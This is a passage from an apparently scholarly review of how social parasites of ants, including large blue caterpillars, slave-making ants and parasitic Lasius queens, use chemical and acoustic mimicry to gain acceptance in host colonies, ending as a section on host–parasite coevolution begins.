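Akino and co-workers showed in 1999 that *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars make ant-like hydrocarbons before they have touched an ant. This was the first clear evidence of a caterpillar producing mimics of an ant's recognition cues. The mixture is simple and only roughly resembles the odour of *Myrmica* ants, with *M. schencki* the closest match. This is enough to get the caterpillar into the nest because foragers are not very discriminating. The beetle *Platyusa* also makes a rough copy, but Naragon places it at the nest's edge, whereas a cuckoo caterpillar has to live among the brood.

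After it arrives, the caterpillar can make further compounds. In 2004, Karsten Schönrogge and co-workers reported an experiment in which *M. schencki* and two other ants, *M. sabuleti* and *M. rubra*, reared caterpillars for three weeks. The team compared the caterpillars' hydrocarbons with those of the workers tending them, then isolated some caterpillars for four days and measured their hydrocarbons again.

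| Ants that reared the caterpillars | Similarity to those ants after three weeks | Similarity after four days alone |
|---|---|---|
| *M. schencki*, the natural host | 42% | Unchanged |
| *M. sabuleti* and *M. rubra* | 78% and 73% | 52% and 56% |

The caterpillars matched the non-host ants more closely than the host ants. This resemblance faded when the caterpillars were isolated, so they had probably acquired much of it from the colony. In isolation they also gained six compounds that they had not carried before entering the nest and could not have picked up from *M. sabuleti* or *M. rubra*. Five of the six occur on *M. schencki*.

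Schönrogge and co-workers concluded that caterpillars can make these compounds in any nest but largely suppress production in the nests of other ants, where the compounds would be foreign cues. In *M. schencki* nests, the same compounds might raise the caterpillar's standing among the brood. Unlike *Sceptobius*, which seems to stop making hydrocarbons permanently, the caterpillars resumed production within days.

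A caterpillar can therefore use either form of mimicry, depending on which ants pick it up. It makes more of the host's compounds itself when it is in its usual host's nest, and relies on acquired ones when it is in another species' nest. Caterpillars survive best with *M. schencki* even though they were only 42% chemically similar to it, so a few of the compounds may matter far more to the ants than the rest.

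### Two regions, two hosts

If caterpillars make compounds that suit one host, populations that use different hosts should make different compounds. Thomas, Elmes and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants*. The butterfly *Maculinea rebeli* seemed to depend on the ant *Myrmica schencki* in south-western Europe and on *Myrmica sabuleti* in Poland. The odours of these two ants differ more than those of any other known pair of *Myrmica* species. The butterflies from the two regions look the same, and the usual genetic markers did not separate them.

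The team first compared the nests that caterpillars entered with the nests that butterflies left. They studied three populations in the Spanish Pyrenees for five years and one in south-eastern Poland for four years. To estimate how many caterpillars each ant species adopted, they counted eggs on gentians and used bait to find which species foraged beneath each plant. Earlier work had shown that caterpillars survive equally well on plants in different species' territories, and that foragers of each species are equally likely to pick them up. The team then traced newly emerged butterflies to their nests and dug up other nests to count pupae.

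| | Spain | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillars adopted by *M. schencki* | 24% | 28% |
| Survivors from *M. schencki* nests | 100% | 0% |
| Survivors from *M. sabuleti* nests | 0% | 77% |
| Survivors from *M. scabrinodis* nests | 0% | 23% |

*M. schencki* took in about a quarter of the caterpillars in each region, but reared all the survivors in Spain and none in Poland. *M. scabrinodis*, a close relative of *M. sabuleti* with a similar odour, reared some of the Polish caterpillars. The Polish adoption sample was much smaller than the Spanish one, but the difference in survival is too large to be explained by sample size. The team also saw Polish *M. schencki* workers throw out mutilated caterpillars that foragers had brought in a few hours earlier.

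Local conditions or local ants might still have caused the difference, so the team brought caterpillars from both regions into the laboratory and gave them to *M. schencki* and *M. sabuleti* colonies from eastern France, where the ants had never met the butterfly. Each of the 22 test colonies had 50 workers and five ant larvae, and received caterpillars in groups of seven. After 17 days, caterpillars had again survived better with the ant that hosts them in their own region. The difference was statistically significant in *M. sabuleti* colonies (*p* = 0.015) and just short of the usual threshold for significance in *M. schencki* colonies (*p* = 0.054). These ants were well fed, which makes them more tolerant than wild ones.

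### Which brood do workers save first?

A caterpillar's survival shows whether ants tolerate it, but not how much they value it compared with their own young. To measure that, Thomas and colleagues disturbed small colonies and recorded the order in which workers rescued the brood. Workers normally save pupae first, then large larvae, then small ones.

Each colony had 20 workers, five ant pupae, five large larvae, five small larvae and five caterpillars. Three hours after introducing the caterpillars, and again a week later, the researchers uncovered the brood chamber, exposing it to light, and moved the cover to a damp pad nearby. They watched which items the workers carried to the new shelter.

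After three hours, workers rarely rescued caterpillars from either region, and when they did, they took them last. After a week with their natural host, caterpillars ranked equal first with the ants' own pupae and significantly ahead of the small larvae. After a week with the other ant, workers rescued only 20% of the caterpillars and ranked them well below the small larvae.

The caterpillars were still no larger than the ants' pupae and large larvae, so unusual size does not explain their high rank. The researchers used only three to eight colonies for each combination. But the test probably underestimated how badly caterpillars did with the wrong ants, because many had already died and the researchers could test only the survivors.

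### What the caterpillars make when they are alone

The team also measured the hydrocarbons on the caterpillars before they met any ants, after six weeks in a laboratory nest, and after five more days alone without food. Compounds borrowed from the ants fade in isolation, and Thomas and colleagues think hunger also prompts caterpillars to release their own secretions.

After six weeks, the caterpillars' odour was closer to that of the ants that had reared them than it had been before adoption. When caterpillars reared by ants other than their natural host were then alone, their odour shifted back towards that of their natural host.

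| Caterpillars | Compounds lost in isolation | Compounds gained in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, reared by *M. sabuleti* | 1-methyl-tricosane, absent from *M. schencki* | Heptacosane and 3-methyl-tricosane, typical of *M. schencki* |
| Polish, reared by *M. schencki* | Dotriacontane and octacosane, undetectable on *M. sabuleti* | Docosane, typical of *M. sabuleti* |

The caterpillars had no contact with their natural host in these experiments, so they could not have taken the new compounds from it. Two of the three, docosane and 3-methyl-tricosane, were also absent before adoption. This is strong evidence that the caterpillars add their own host-specific compounds after entering a nest, and that the two populations add different ones.

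However, the caterpillars presumably get part of their disguise from the colony. When the team isolated Polish caterpillars that had lived with *M. sabuleti*, their natural host, their odour became less like the ants'. Spanish caterpillars reared by *M. schencki* did not change significantly when isolated. Each group contained only three to five caterpillars, so the difference between regions may not be reliable.

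The experiment also did not test whether ants respond to the compounds that appeared, heptacosane and docosane. Both are linear alkanes, the class that usually matters least for recognition. Adding each compound to a caterpillar or a lure would show whether it affects the ants' behaviour or only accompanies other changes that do.

### One host or several

The contrast between Spain and Poland suggests that each population specialises on one ant or a pair of very similar ones. Populations in Italy are less uniform. Casacci, Schönrogge and colleagues (2019), in *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants*, studied *Maculinea rebeli* at six sites from the Alps to the southern Apennines. They found 137 full-grown caterpillars or pupae in 52 of the 186 *Myrmica* nests they examined.

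Counting only survivors can mislead us about which ants are good hosts. Suppose that, of 100 caterpillars, 80 enter nests of one ant species and eight survive, while 20 enter nests of another and two survive. The first species has reared four times as many, but a caterpillar's chance of survival is one in ten with either. Casacci and colleagues therefore compared the number of survivors with the number of eggs laid near each species' nests the summer before.

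| Site | Ants that reared survivors | Survival, allowing for eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Bardineto and S. Agostino | *M. schencki* | Only with *M. schencki* |
| Col di Tenda | *M. schencki* and *M. lobicornis* | Better with *M. schencki* |
| Oulx | *M. schencki* and *M. lobicornis* | No significant difference |
| Campitello | *M. schencki* and *M. sabuleti* | Similar with both |
| Collelongo | *M. schencki* and *M. sabuleti* | Similar with both, but only three nests held survivors |

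*M. schencki* was a host at every site, as it is in Spain. At Campitello, though, it was no better a host than *M. sabuleti*, in whose nests Spanish caterpillars die. No caterpillar survived with *M. scabrinodis*, even though about half the eggs at two sites were near its nests.

The ants' odours partly explain this pattern. The *M. sabuleti* workers at Campitello smelled quite different from those at Col di Tenda, and more like the caterpillars. No caterpillars survived with *M. sabuleti* at Col di Tenda. The ants might differ because of their diet or habitat, or because they belong to two species that biologists have not yet told apart.

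Across the sites, caterpillars survived better with ants whose hydrocarbons were more similar to their own. This similarity explained about 29% of the variation in estimated survival. Nash, Als and colleagues found in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly* that *Maculinea alcon* also exploits colonies more easily when its chemical match is closer. Casacci and colleagues measured caterpillars only before adoption, so the 29% figure does not include the effect of compounds that caterpillars add inside the nest. The full effect of odour could be larger.

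The butterflies at Campitello may be true generalists, or two specialised races may live there side by side. Host records alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Giving caterpillars from a single mother to both ant species would help, since a specialist's offspring should do well with only one.

A generalist caterpillar could match the odours of two host ants in two ways. Suppose one ant carries compounds A, B and C, and the other carries A, B and D. The caterpillar could make only the shared compounds, A and B, or it could make all four. In 2004, chemists working on *Maculinea rebeli* in central Europe called the first an "intersection-odour" and the second an "aggregate-odour". The caterpillars they studied had an aggregate odour before adoption, with some compounds specific to the ant *Myrmica sabuleti* and others specific to *Myrmica schencki*. The chemists took this as a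 sign that the caterpillars were predisposed to use several hosts.

An aggregate odour should be risky if workers attack anything that carries a foreign compound, because *M. schencki* workers would find *M. sabuleti* compounds on the caterpillar and *M. sabuleti* workers would find *M. schencki* compounds. An intersection odour would avoid this. The aggregate would work better if workers looked for certain familiar compounds, or if the foreign ones were too weak or uninformative to provoke them. The caterpillar might also stop making the unsuitable compounds once it is inside the nest, as Schönrogge's caterpillars apparently did. The chemists' finding concerns the odour that caterpillars have when foragers pick them up, and foragers accept a wide range of odours.

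### Why a poor match can pass until food runs short

Biologists who reared *Maculinea rebeli* in the laboratory found that it did well with many ant species that almost never rear it in the wild, and some doubted that the butterfly had a specific host. Elmes and colleagues suspected that food explained the difference, because laboratory colonies usually have plenty and wild colonies often run short.

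When *Myrmica* colonies starve, workers eat their own brood, starting with eggs and small larvae and moving on to large larvae and pupae. Workers that rank a caterpillar with their pupae should therefore kill most of their own larvae before it, but if they rank it below their small larvae, it should be among the first to die.

To test this, Elmes and colleagues set up four colonies of each of four ant species, with 50 workers in each colony. They gave each colony up to four caterpillars and fed it well for about four weeks. For the next four weeks, they cut the food to below the estimated minimum the ants needed to survive. Each worker's weekly ration was then 0.07 milligrams of sugar and 7% of a full-grown fruit fly larva, with a small allowance added for the caterpillars.

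| Ant | Caterpillars when food was cut | Alive four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| *M. schencki* (natural host) | 16 | 11 |
| *M. scabrinodis* | 14 | 6 |
| *M. sabuleti* | 9 | 1 |
| *M. rubra* | 13 | 1 |

No caterpillar had died in the two weeks before the food ran short. In earlier work with well-fed colonies, at least 99% of established caterpillars had survived a similar period with either *M. schencki* or other ants. Survival therefore seems to have depended on the ant species only when food was short.

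The ants probably killed many of the caterpillars rather than letting them starve. The researchers did not see the killings, but they found caterpillars with fresh bite wounds and two that ants had bitten in half. Workers in well-fed colonies discard dead caterpillars whole, but these starving ants chewed most of theirs to pieces and ate them.

A hungry caterpillar may make matters worse for itself by begging more often or giving off chemicals that draw attention to it. In Schönrogge's experiment, caterpillars from the wrong nests began making *M. schencki* compounds once they were alone, and Thomas and colleagues link such secretion to hunger. If hunger has the same effect inside a nest, a caterpillar living with *M. sabuleti* would start to smell foreign just as the workers become less tolerant. Nobody measured the caterpillars' odour during the shortage, so this is only a plausible explanation.

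Reeve's model of acceptance thresholds would predict that workers become stricter when food is scarce. Feeding a caterpillar does the colony little harm when food is plentiful, but much more when the colony's own larvae are starving.

One weakness of the experiment is that it had no well-fed colonies to compare with the starving ones, because caterpillars of this rare butterfly were hard to obtain. Another is that the *M. schencki* colonies came from the same part of France as the caterpillars, while the other ants came from England. Elmes and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter, since odours vary less within a *Myrmica* species than between species. But Casacci and colleagues later found that *M. sabuleti* can smell very different at two Italian sites, so a colony's origin may matter more than Elmes and colleagues thought.

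Colonies of the same species also varied. One *M. scabrinodis* colony kept all four of its caterpillars through the food shortage. In general, colonies that had accepted more caterpillars at the start killed fewer of them later. Once the researchers accounted for initial acceptance, they could no longer detect a separate effect of ant species. The same sensitivity to a foreign odour might cause a colony to reject some caterpillars at first and kill others when food runs out.

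The experiment also leaves uncertain how highly *M. schencki* workers value the caterpillars. Milius, in *Caterpillar noise tricks ants into service*, describes workers killing their own brood during a famine to feed a caterpillar. Elmes and colleagues reasoned that if caterpillars had the status of queens, starving *M. schencki* workers should also give up food they needed themselves, and so lose more weight or die sooner than other ants, but they found no sign of either.

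### A queen's sound

Odour might not be the only reason workers put a caterpillar ahead of their own larvae. Adult *Myrmica* ants chirp by raising and lowering the end of the abdomen, which rubs a spike against a ridged plate. Ant larvae are silent, but large blue caterpillars and pupae make sounds that resemble the adults' chirps.

Barbero, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Queen Ants Make Distinctive Sounds That Are Mimicked by a Butterfly Social Parasite*, recorded the ant *Myrmica schencki* and the butterfly *Maculinea rebeli* when they were calm, whereas earlier recordings had used distressed insects. They found that queen and worker ants sound different, and that the caterpillars and pupae sound more like queens than workers.

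| | Main frequency (hertz) | Pulse rate (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| *M. schencki* workers | 1,132 | 39 |
| *M. schencki* queens | 812 | 35 |
| *Maculinea rebeli* pupae | 531 | 13 |
| *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars | 404 | 13 |

The butterfly's sounds are lower and slower than those of both queen and worker ants. They are closer to a queen's partly because her sounds are lower and slower than a worker's. These measurements alone would not show that an ant confuses a caterpillar with a queen.

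Barbero and colleagues used small speakers to play worker ants the sounds of other workers, queens, and *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars and pupae. Workers gathered at the speaker and touched it with their antennae whether they heard workers or queens. When they heard a queen, they more often stood on the speaker in the posture they use to guard something valuable. Pupa sounds produced this response as often as queen sounds did, and caterpillar sounds slightly less often. According to Physics Today's *Butterflies that trick ants with sound*, there was no direct evidence before this study that ants signal social status by sound.

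Sound does not explain why the butterfly depends on particular ants. Queens of *M. schencki*, *M. sabuleti* and *M. scabrinodis* sound alike, so a caterpillar that sounds like a queen should do equally well with all three. But in western Europe, *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars die more than 30 times as often with *M. sabuleti* as with *M. schencki*. The researchers suggest that odour gets a caterpillar accepted and sound then raises its rank in the colony.

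The rescue test suggests that sound cannot raise a caterpillar's rank without the right odour. After a week with the wrong ant, caterpillars ranked below the smallest larvae, although they could presumably make the same sounds as in the right nest. Sound might add to the effect of odour, but Thomas and colleagues did not separate the two.

Predatory caterpillars also make queen-like sounds, even though workers do not feed them. The sounds of *Maculinea arion* pupae and pre-adoption caterpillars were closer to ant sounds than those of *Maculinea rebeli*, but the sounds of *Maculinea arion* caterpillars already in the nest were less close. *Butterfly larvae mimic queen ant* (2014) describes later work by Sala, Casacci and co-workers, who played the sounds of several large blues to ants. Workers responded most strongly to the sounds of cuckoo caterpillars recorded after adoption and predatory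 caterpillars recorded before it. Predatory caterpillars may therefore use sound mainly to get into the nest, and cuckoo caterpillars to get better care once inside.

### A parasitic ant that resembles the queen

The parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi* may combine the same two kinds of mimicry. It is a rare inquiline with no workers of its own, and its queens live alongside the host's queens in nests of *M. scabrinodis*. Casacci, Barbero and colleagues (2021) studied it in *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*.

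The first experiment was a rescue test. In each of nine trials, nine host workers had to move nine pupae out of a bright light: three parasites, three of their own future queens and three workers. The host workers tended to take the parasite pupae first, then the queen pupae, then the worker pupae.

Queens of the parasite and the host had the same 45 hydrocarbons. A statistical model that sorted ants by their hydrocarbon profiles classified parasite queens as host queens in 27% of cases, but almost never misclassified the host's workers or males. The model still distinguished most parasite queens from host queens, although Casacci and colleagues call the imitation perfect.

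The researchers think the parasite probably makes the compounds itself, because its queens were no closer in odour to host queens from their own colony than to those from other colonies. If the parasite queens took their odour from the nest, they should match their own colony best. But the researchers sampled only seven queens of each species, from three colonies, and had too few parasites for an isolation test. They also argue that the parasite would struggle to acquire enough hydrocarbon by contact, since it has as much per square millimetre as a host queen. This is weak evidence, because the parasite has only about half the surface to cover. The two ants are close relatives, so shared ancestry could explain some of the resemblance.

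The parasite queens' sounds differed from those of host queens and host workers, but were closer to those of host queens. The team played the parasite queens' sounds to groups of ten workers, along with the sounds of host queens, host workers and white noise. Workers approached the speaker, touched it and stayed on it as often for parasite queens as for their own. All the ant sounds attracted workers more than white noise did, and only white noise drove any away.

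A speaker has no ant odour, so the playback experiments with this ant and with the butterfly show that sound alone can change how workers behave. They do not show how much sound helps a parasite in a nest, because standing on a speaker is a different behaviour from feeding a caterpillar or keeping it alive during a famine. Both teams also played complete recordings, so it is unclear which features of the sound the workers respond to.

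The rescue test on *Myrmica karavajevi* used pupae, but the recordings came from adult queens, so the queens' sounds cannot explain why workers saved the pupae first. A more direct test for the butterfly would compare caterpillars that can make sounds with silenced ones in the same nests, with too little food for all the brood.

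## Changing the hosts instead of the disguise

Slave-making ants steal brood that grows up with their odour, so they smell familiar to the captive ants even if the two species smell different. Other parasites use secretions that scatter adult hosts, calm them, or make them attack one another.

### Captives that learn their captors' odour

Slave-making ants exploit the ability of many ants to live in mixed colonies. Experimenters can form such colonies from newly emerged ants of different genera, or even subfamilies, according to *Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves*. But workers of *Manica rubida*, which slave-making ants do not normally raid, make more mistakes with strangers after living with *Formica selysi* or *Tetramorium caespitum*, perhaps because those species smell so different from their own.

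Captives in a natural slave-maker nest have even more odours to learn. *Polyergus breviceps* raids several *Formica* colonies each year, so its captives grow up among their captors and workers from several host colonies. In *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition*, Torres and Tsutsui (2016) compared captive and free-living *Formica altipetens* in eastern Arizona. They took 19 host workers from each of ten *P. breviceps* nests and ten free-living colonies, compared their DNA at 11 variable sites and measured their hydrocarbons. Captives from the same nest varied more, both genetically and chemically, than free-living nestmates did.

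The researchers also placed three host workers with three ants from a foreign colony, and captive hosts were less aggressive than free-living ones. These behavioural tests used ants collected a year before those in the chemical study. The results fit the idea that captives learn a wider range of odours and so accept more strangers. They do not show whether each captive has one broad template or several separate ones.

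A parasite can also make a colony less aggressive without changing any worker's template. *Born in an Alien Nest* reports that bumblebee workers are less aggressive in parasitised colonies, and suggests this may be partly because females of the parasite *Bombus vestalis* kill the older workers, which are the most aggressive.

### Giving captives a new odour

Biologists call *Formica sanguinea* a facultative slave-maker because it raids other *Formica* species, especially *Formica fusca*, but its workers can also forage and rear brood themselves. Its captives acquire some of *F. sanguinea*'s heavier hydrocarbons, which free-living *F. fusca* lack, but *F. sanguinea* does not copy its host's blend.

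*Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves* tested whether captives need contact with *F. sanguinea* to remain acceptable to their nestmates. Tomasz Włodarczyk collected eight colonies in north-eastern Poland. Captives made up an estimated 8 to 57% of the workers in these colonies. Włodarczyk formed three smaller groups from each colony: one of *F. sanguinea* alone, one of *F. fusca* alone and one with both species.

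Between 40 and 79 days later, Włodarczyk put single ants from these groups in a dish with four workers from the original colony. Carbon dioxide kept the single ant still so its behaviour would not provoke a fight. Each test lasted five minutes, and the person who scored the videos did not know which colony the ants came from. The table gives the number of tests with any aggression, including open mandibles.

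| Ant in the dish | Aggression from *F. sanguinea* | Aggression from *F. fusca* captives |
|---|---|---|
| *F. fusca* from the same colony | 8 of 24 | 2 of 25 |
| Former nestmate, *F. fusca* kept with *F. sanguinea* | 12 of 23 | 2 of 24 |
| Former nestmate, *F. fusca* kept without *F. sanguinea* | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Former nestmate, *F. sanguinea* kept without *F. fusca* | 10 of 24 | 2 of 21 |
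| Free-living *F. fusca* | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| *F. sanguinea* from another colony | 22 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

Workers attacked captives that had lived without *F. sanguinea* as often as they attacked free-living *F. fusca*. Separation from the original colony alone did not cause this, because captives kept in mixed groups did not provoke significantly more aggression than ordinary nestmates. Captives therefore seem to need a continuing supply of their captors' odour, while *F. sanguinea* does not seem to need the captives' odour.

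The experiment was behavioural, so it doesn't identify the chemical change that provoked the attacks. The isolated captives had probably lost compounds rather than gained foreign ones. This seems to contradict the undesirable-present rule, unless workers judge proportions, so that the captives' own compounds seemed excessive.

Captives were less aggressive than their captors towards slave-makers (*F. sanguinea*) from other colonies, showing aggression in only 7 of 24 tests, compared with 22 for their captors. Both species reacted aggressively to another ant, *Formica polyctena*, in every test, so the captives were not simply timid. Learning a mixture of odours may make captives more accepting of strangers, although the two species could also differ in which hydrocarbons they notice.

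The North American ant *Formica aserva* seems to use the same strategy. Scheckel (2022), in *Chemical and ecological analyses of host specificity in the facultative kidnapper ant*, studied the species in northern California and found that its hydrocarbons were no closer to those of its hosts than to those of *Formica* species it does not exploit. The captives' hydrocarbons, however, were closer to those of *F. aserva* than to those of free-living ants of their own species.

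Scheckel then separated the species. The captives' hydrocarbons changed considerably, while those of *F. aserva* changed only slightly. Former nestmates were more aggressive to each other when they met again after a long separation. Both the chemical and behavioural results suggest that *F. aserva* supplies much of the colony's common odour.

Captives can also change their captors' odour if there are unusually many of them. When an experimenter gave *F. sanguinea* colonies many *F. polyctena* pupae, the *F. sanguinea* workers smelled more like *F. polyctena* once the pupae had become adults. *F. sanguinea* from other colonies then attacked these workers.

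### When the captors are still few

A young *F. sanguinea* colony has mostly host workers, because its queen starts it in a host nest. The first *F. sanguinea* workers are too few to give the rest of the colony their odour. Włodarczyk and Schmitt (2025) found in *Coming out from the shadows* that these workers develop their species' odour gradually after they emerge.

The researchers used a statistical model to give each hydrocarbon sample a score, which is higher the more closely the sample resembles *F. sanguinea* rather than *F. fusca*. The table gives the scores predicted by their fitted equations for colonies with different shares of *F. sanguinea* workers.

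| Ants | 20% *F. sanguinea* | 80% *F. sanguinea* |
|---|---|---|
| *F. fusca* captives | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Newly emerged *F. sanguinea* | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Mature *F. sanguinea* | 0.54 | 1.13 |

Newly emerged *F. sanguinea* had scores not detectably different from those of the captives around them, while mature workers scored higher. Newly emerged workers also had less hydrocarbon. According to the fitted equations, they would have about a third as much as mature workers, after allowing for body size, in a colony with equal numbers of the two species. The captives' odour became more like their captors' as the share of *F. sanguinea* rose.

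Włodarczyk and Schmitt tested whether young *F. sanguinea* need contact with other ants to develop their odour. They isolated the ants in pairs before they emerged and measured their hydrocarbons at ages of up to 40 days. The hydrocarbons typical of *F. sanguinea* increased without contact with the colony, while the amount of hydrocarbons typical of *F. fusca* did not change significantly.

The isolated ants had probably acquired some host odour before they emerged. For the first few weeks, their hydrocarbons were closer to those of free-living *F. fusca* related to their captives than to those of unrelated *F. fusca*. By 35 to 40 days, this difference was no longer clear.

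To test for active mimicry, the researchers also kept young *F. sanguinea* with either clean glass beads or beads coated with *F. fusca* hydrocarbons. They added docosane to the coating as a tracer. After 12 to 15 days, the ants had picked up traces of docosane, but those with coated beads were no closer to *F. fusca* in odour than those with clean beads. This result does not rule out mimicry, because the test included only nine comparisons and a bead may not stimulate an ant as a living nestmate would.

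Włodarczyk and Schmitt propose that the gradual change gives host workers time to learn the new odour. But all of this evidence is chemical and does not show that hosts need the delay. Newly emerged ants of other species also build up their coat gradually, so *F. sanguinea* may benefit from the delay without having evolved it for this purpose.

The hosts' need to learn the new odour could also help explain why some other slave-makers evolved mimicry. If captives always form a large majority, the captors cannot easily change the colony's odour, and the captives would more easily accept captor workers that resemble them.

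### Sprays that scatter or calm defenders

Brood stolen by slave-maker ants can learn a new odour after the raid, but the adults defending the brood have already learned their own colony's odour. Mapping Ignorance's *Chemical warfare and slave-maker ants* (2015) notes that raids often kill the queen and many workers, and that few colonies survive. Some raiders disrupt the defence with secretions from the Dufour's gland, which opens near the tip of the abdomen.

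In 1971, Fred Regnier and Edward O. Wilson described such a secretion in the North American slave-making ant *Formica subintegra*. Each worker has a greatly enlarged Dufour's gland that holds about 700 micrograms of decyl, dodecyl and tetradecyl acetates. Raiders spray these compounds at the defenders. The spray attracts other raiders but alarms the defenders and makes them scatter. Regnier and Wilson called the acetates "propaganda substances".

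Many *Formica* ants raise an alarm with undecane, a light hydrocarbon that evaporates quickly. The acetates also act as an alarm signal, but they are heavier and evaporate more slowly, so they could keep defenders confused for longer. Regnier and Wilson identified the compounds and observed how ants responded to them. By using the acetates, *F. subintegra* can succeed even if the defenders recognise it as an enemy.

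A young *Polyergus* queen also uses her Dufour's gland when she invades a host nest, but biologists disagree about what the secretion does. In 1988, Howard Topoff and co-workers concluded that the secretion of *P. breviceps* queens reduces aggression in host workers. In 2000, Alessandra Mori and co-workers described the secretion of *P. rufescens* queens as an appeasement substance, which calms the workers. The same year, Patrizia D'Ettorre and co-workers concluded that it repels the workers, and identified decyl butanoate as an important component.

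Calming workers and repelling them would both reduce the number of bites, so counting attacks cannot show which effect the secretion has. A calm worker should stay near the queen or touch her without biting, while a repelled worker should move away. The secretion might also have different effects at different doses. In either case, chemical and behavioural evidence from *P. rufescens* strongly suggests that the secretion protects the queen, which could help explain how a queen with almost no hydrocarbons survives even when workers notice her.

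The slave-making ant *Temnothorax americanus* can make host workers attack one another. Kleeberg, Evelien Jongepier and Susanne Foitzik applied its Dufour's gland secretion to workers in colonies from 16 populations of two host species, *Temnothorax longispinosus* and *Temnothorax curvispinosus*. In some colonies, workers attacked their treated nestmates.

Colonies that attacked their treated nestmates were less aggressive towards the slave-maker, and slave-makers were more likely to survive encounters with them. This suggests that the secretion diverts attacks from the invader to other defenders. The behavioural evidence shows that the gland's contents can make nestmates fight, but it doesn't identify the compound responsible. The link with the slave-maker's survival is a correlation, so other differences between colonies could explain some of it.

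### Making workers kill their own queen

Parasitic queens of two *Lasius* species make host workers attack their own mother, the host queen. Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka described this behaviour in *Current Biology* in November 2025. Both species are temporary parasites. *Lasius orientalis* takes over colonies of *Lasius flavus*, and *Lasius umbratus* takes over colonies of *Lasius japonicus*.

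Shimada and Tanaka, who keep ants as a hobby, made the observations in captive colonies. Takasuka, a biologist at Kyushu University, found Shimada's online account three years after its publication and organised the findings into a scientific paper (Myrmecological News Blog, *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius*, 2026).

The intruder first needs the host colony's odour. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) describes experimenters housing a parasitic queen overnight with a few host workers and cocoons. Takasuka says workers would have attacked her immediately if she had gone straight into the nest.

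It is still unclear how *L. orientalis* acquires the odour in nature. Tomma (2025), in *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother*, reports that the *L. umbratus* queen seized a worker in her mandibles and rubbed it over her body. Even with the chemical attack, the parasite needs her disguise to get close enough to the host queen to use her spray.

The *L. orientalis* queen entered the nest without much resistance. Some workers fed her, and she flicked away any that attacked. After several hours she reached the host queen and sprayed her with fluid from the tip of her abdomen. The workers became agitated and began to attack their mother. Over the next 20 hours the intruder sprayed repeatedly, and the attacks became more violent.

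The workers killed their queen after four days and tore her body in half. They then began to care for the intruder, who laid her first eggs about ten days later. After about a year, the colony had roughly 3,000 workers, all her offspring. *L. umbratus* took over much faster. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports that the intruder sprayed the host queen twice and that the workers killed their mother within half a day.

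Tomma and Science News describe only these two takeovers in detail, one by each parasitic species. Tomma reports 15 sprays in the first, and Science News reports 16. Shimada had also seen host workers kill their queen after an *L. umbratus* intrusion about 20 years earlier, and records from the early 1900s mention *Lasius* workers killing their queens. These reports show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it succeeds or whether two sprays are usually enough for *L. umbratus*.

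The researchers think the fluid is formic acid, which many ants spray when threatened, but they did not confirm this by testing synthetic formic acid. The evidence that a spray triggers the attacks is therefore behavioural, and another compound in the fluid could contribute to the effect or cause it.

Formic acid could turn workers against their queen in at least two ways. In Live Science's *Nothing but a nightmare*, Takasuka suggests that the acid wipes out her odour, so the workers no longer recognise her. Daniel Kronauer, whose laboratory studies clonal raider ants, suggests that it marks her as an intruder, because ants often spray attackers with formic acid, which alerts their nestmates. Both effects could occur at once.

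Experimenters could test these explanations separately by putting small amounts of formic acid on a queen without removing her hydrocarbons, and by masking her odour with a substance that does not alarm ants. They would also need to spray some queens with a harmless liquid, in case being sprayed is enough to provoke an attack. Applying the parasite's fluid to a worker would show whether it turns nestmates against any ant that carries it or only against the queen.

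The intruding queens retreated after each spray of formic acid. In The Debrief's *Watch as this parasitic ant queen deploys a chemical weapon* (2025), Takasuka suggests that they do so because workers would attack them if they smelled of the acid. This fits the idea that the acid is an alarm signal, though an intruder might also retreat to avoid the fighting.

Workers sometimes kill their queen even when no parasite is present. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, observed workers of a *Temnothorax* species driving out or killing their only queen soon after hibernation. Their colonies shrank, but the workers eventually gained by producing many sons from unfertilised eggs. A killing after an invasion therefore does not prove chemical manipulation. The stronger evidence in the *Lasius* cases is that the attacks followed the sprays and became more violent as the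 *L. orientalis* queen repeated her spraying.

The two parasitic *Lasius* species come from separate origins of social parasitism, so inducing host workers to kill their queen probably evolved independently in each. A *Lasius reginae* queen, from the same parasitic group as *L. umbratus*, instead throttles the host queen herself. *Monomorium santschii* and *Tetramorium atratulum* may also manipulate host workers in a similar way, but their subfamily lacks formic acid, so they would have to use other secretions.

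## How hosts evolve in response

Colonies that lose their brood or their queen to a parasite leave fewer descendants. Natural selection should therefore favour inherited traits that help a colony keep parasites out, and then favour parasites that can get past the new defence. Biologists call it coevolution when each side evolves in response to the other.

### What would count as coevolution

*On the Genomic Basis of Mosaic Coevolution in a Social Host-Parasite System* (Macit 2025) defines coevolution as reciprocal evolution driven by the selection that each partner imposes on the other. Evidence for it must therefore show that the host changed because of the parasite and that the parasite changed in return. If a caterpillar evolves a better copy of its host's odour while the host stays the same, only the caterpillar has adapted. Climate can also cause similar changes in both species. If host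 and parasite both have more linear alkanes in dry places, they may simply both need better waterproofing.

Researchers can rarely follow ants for enough generations to observe coevolution, so they compare populations. Many use John Thompson's geographic mosaic theory, which divides a species' range into hot spots, where host and parasite exert strong selection on each other, and cold spots, where they evolve independently, often because the parasite is absent. In *Process rather than pattern*, Nash warns that biologists often treat differences between places as evidence for the theory, although other processes can produce the same differences.

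### A butterfly and two ants in Denmark

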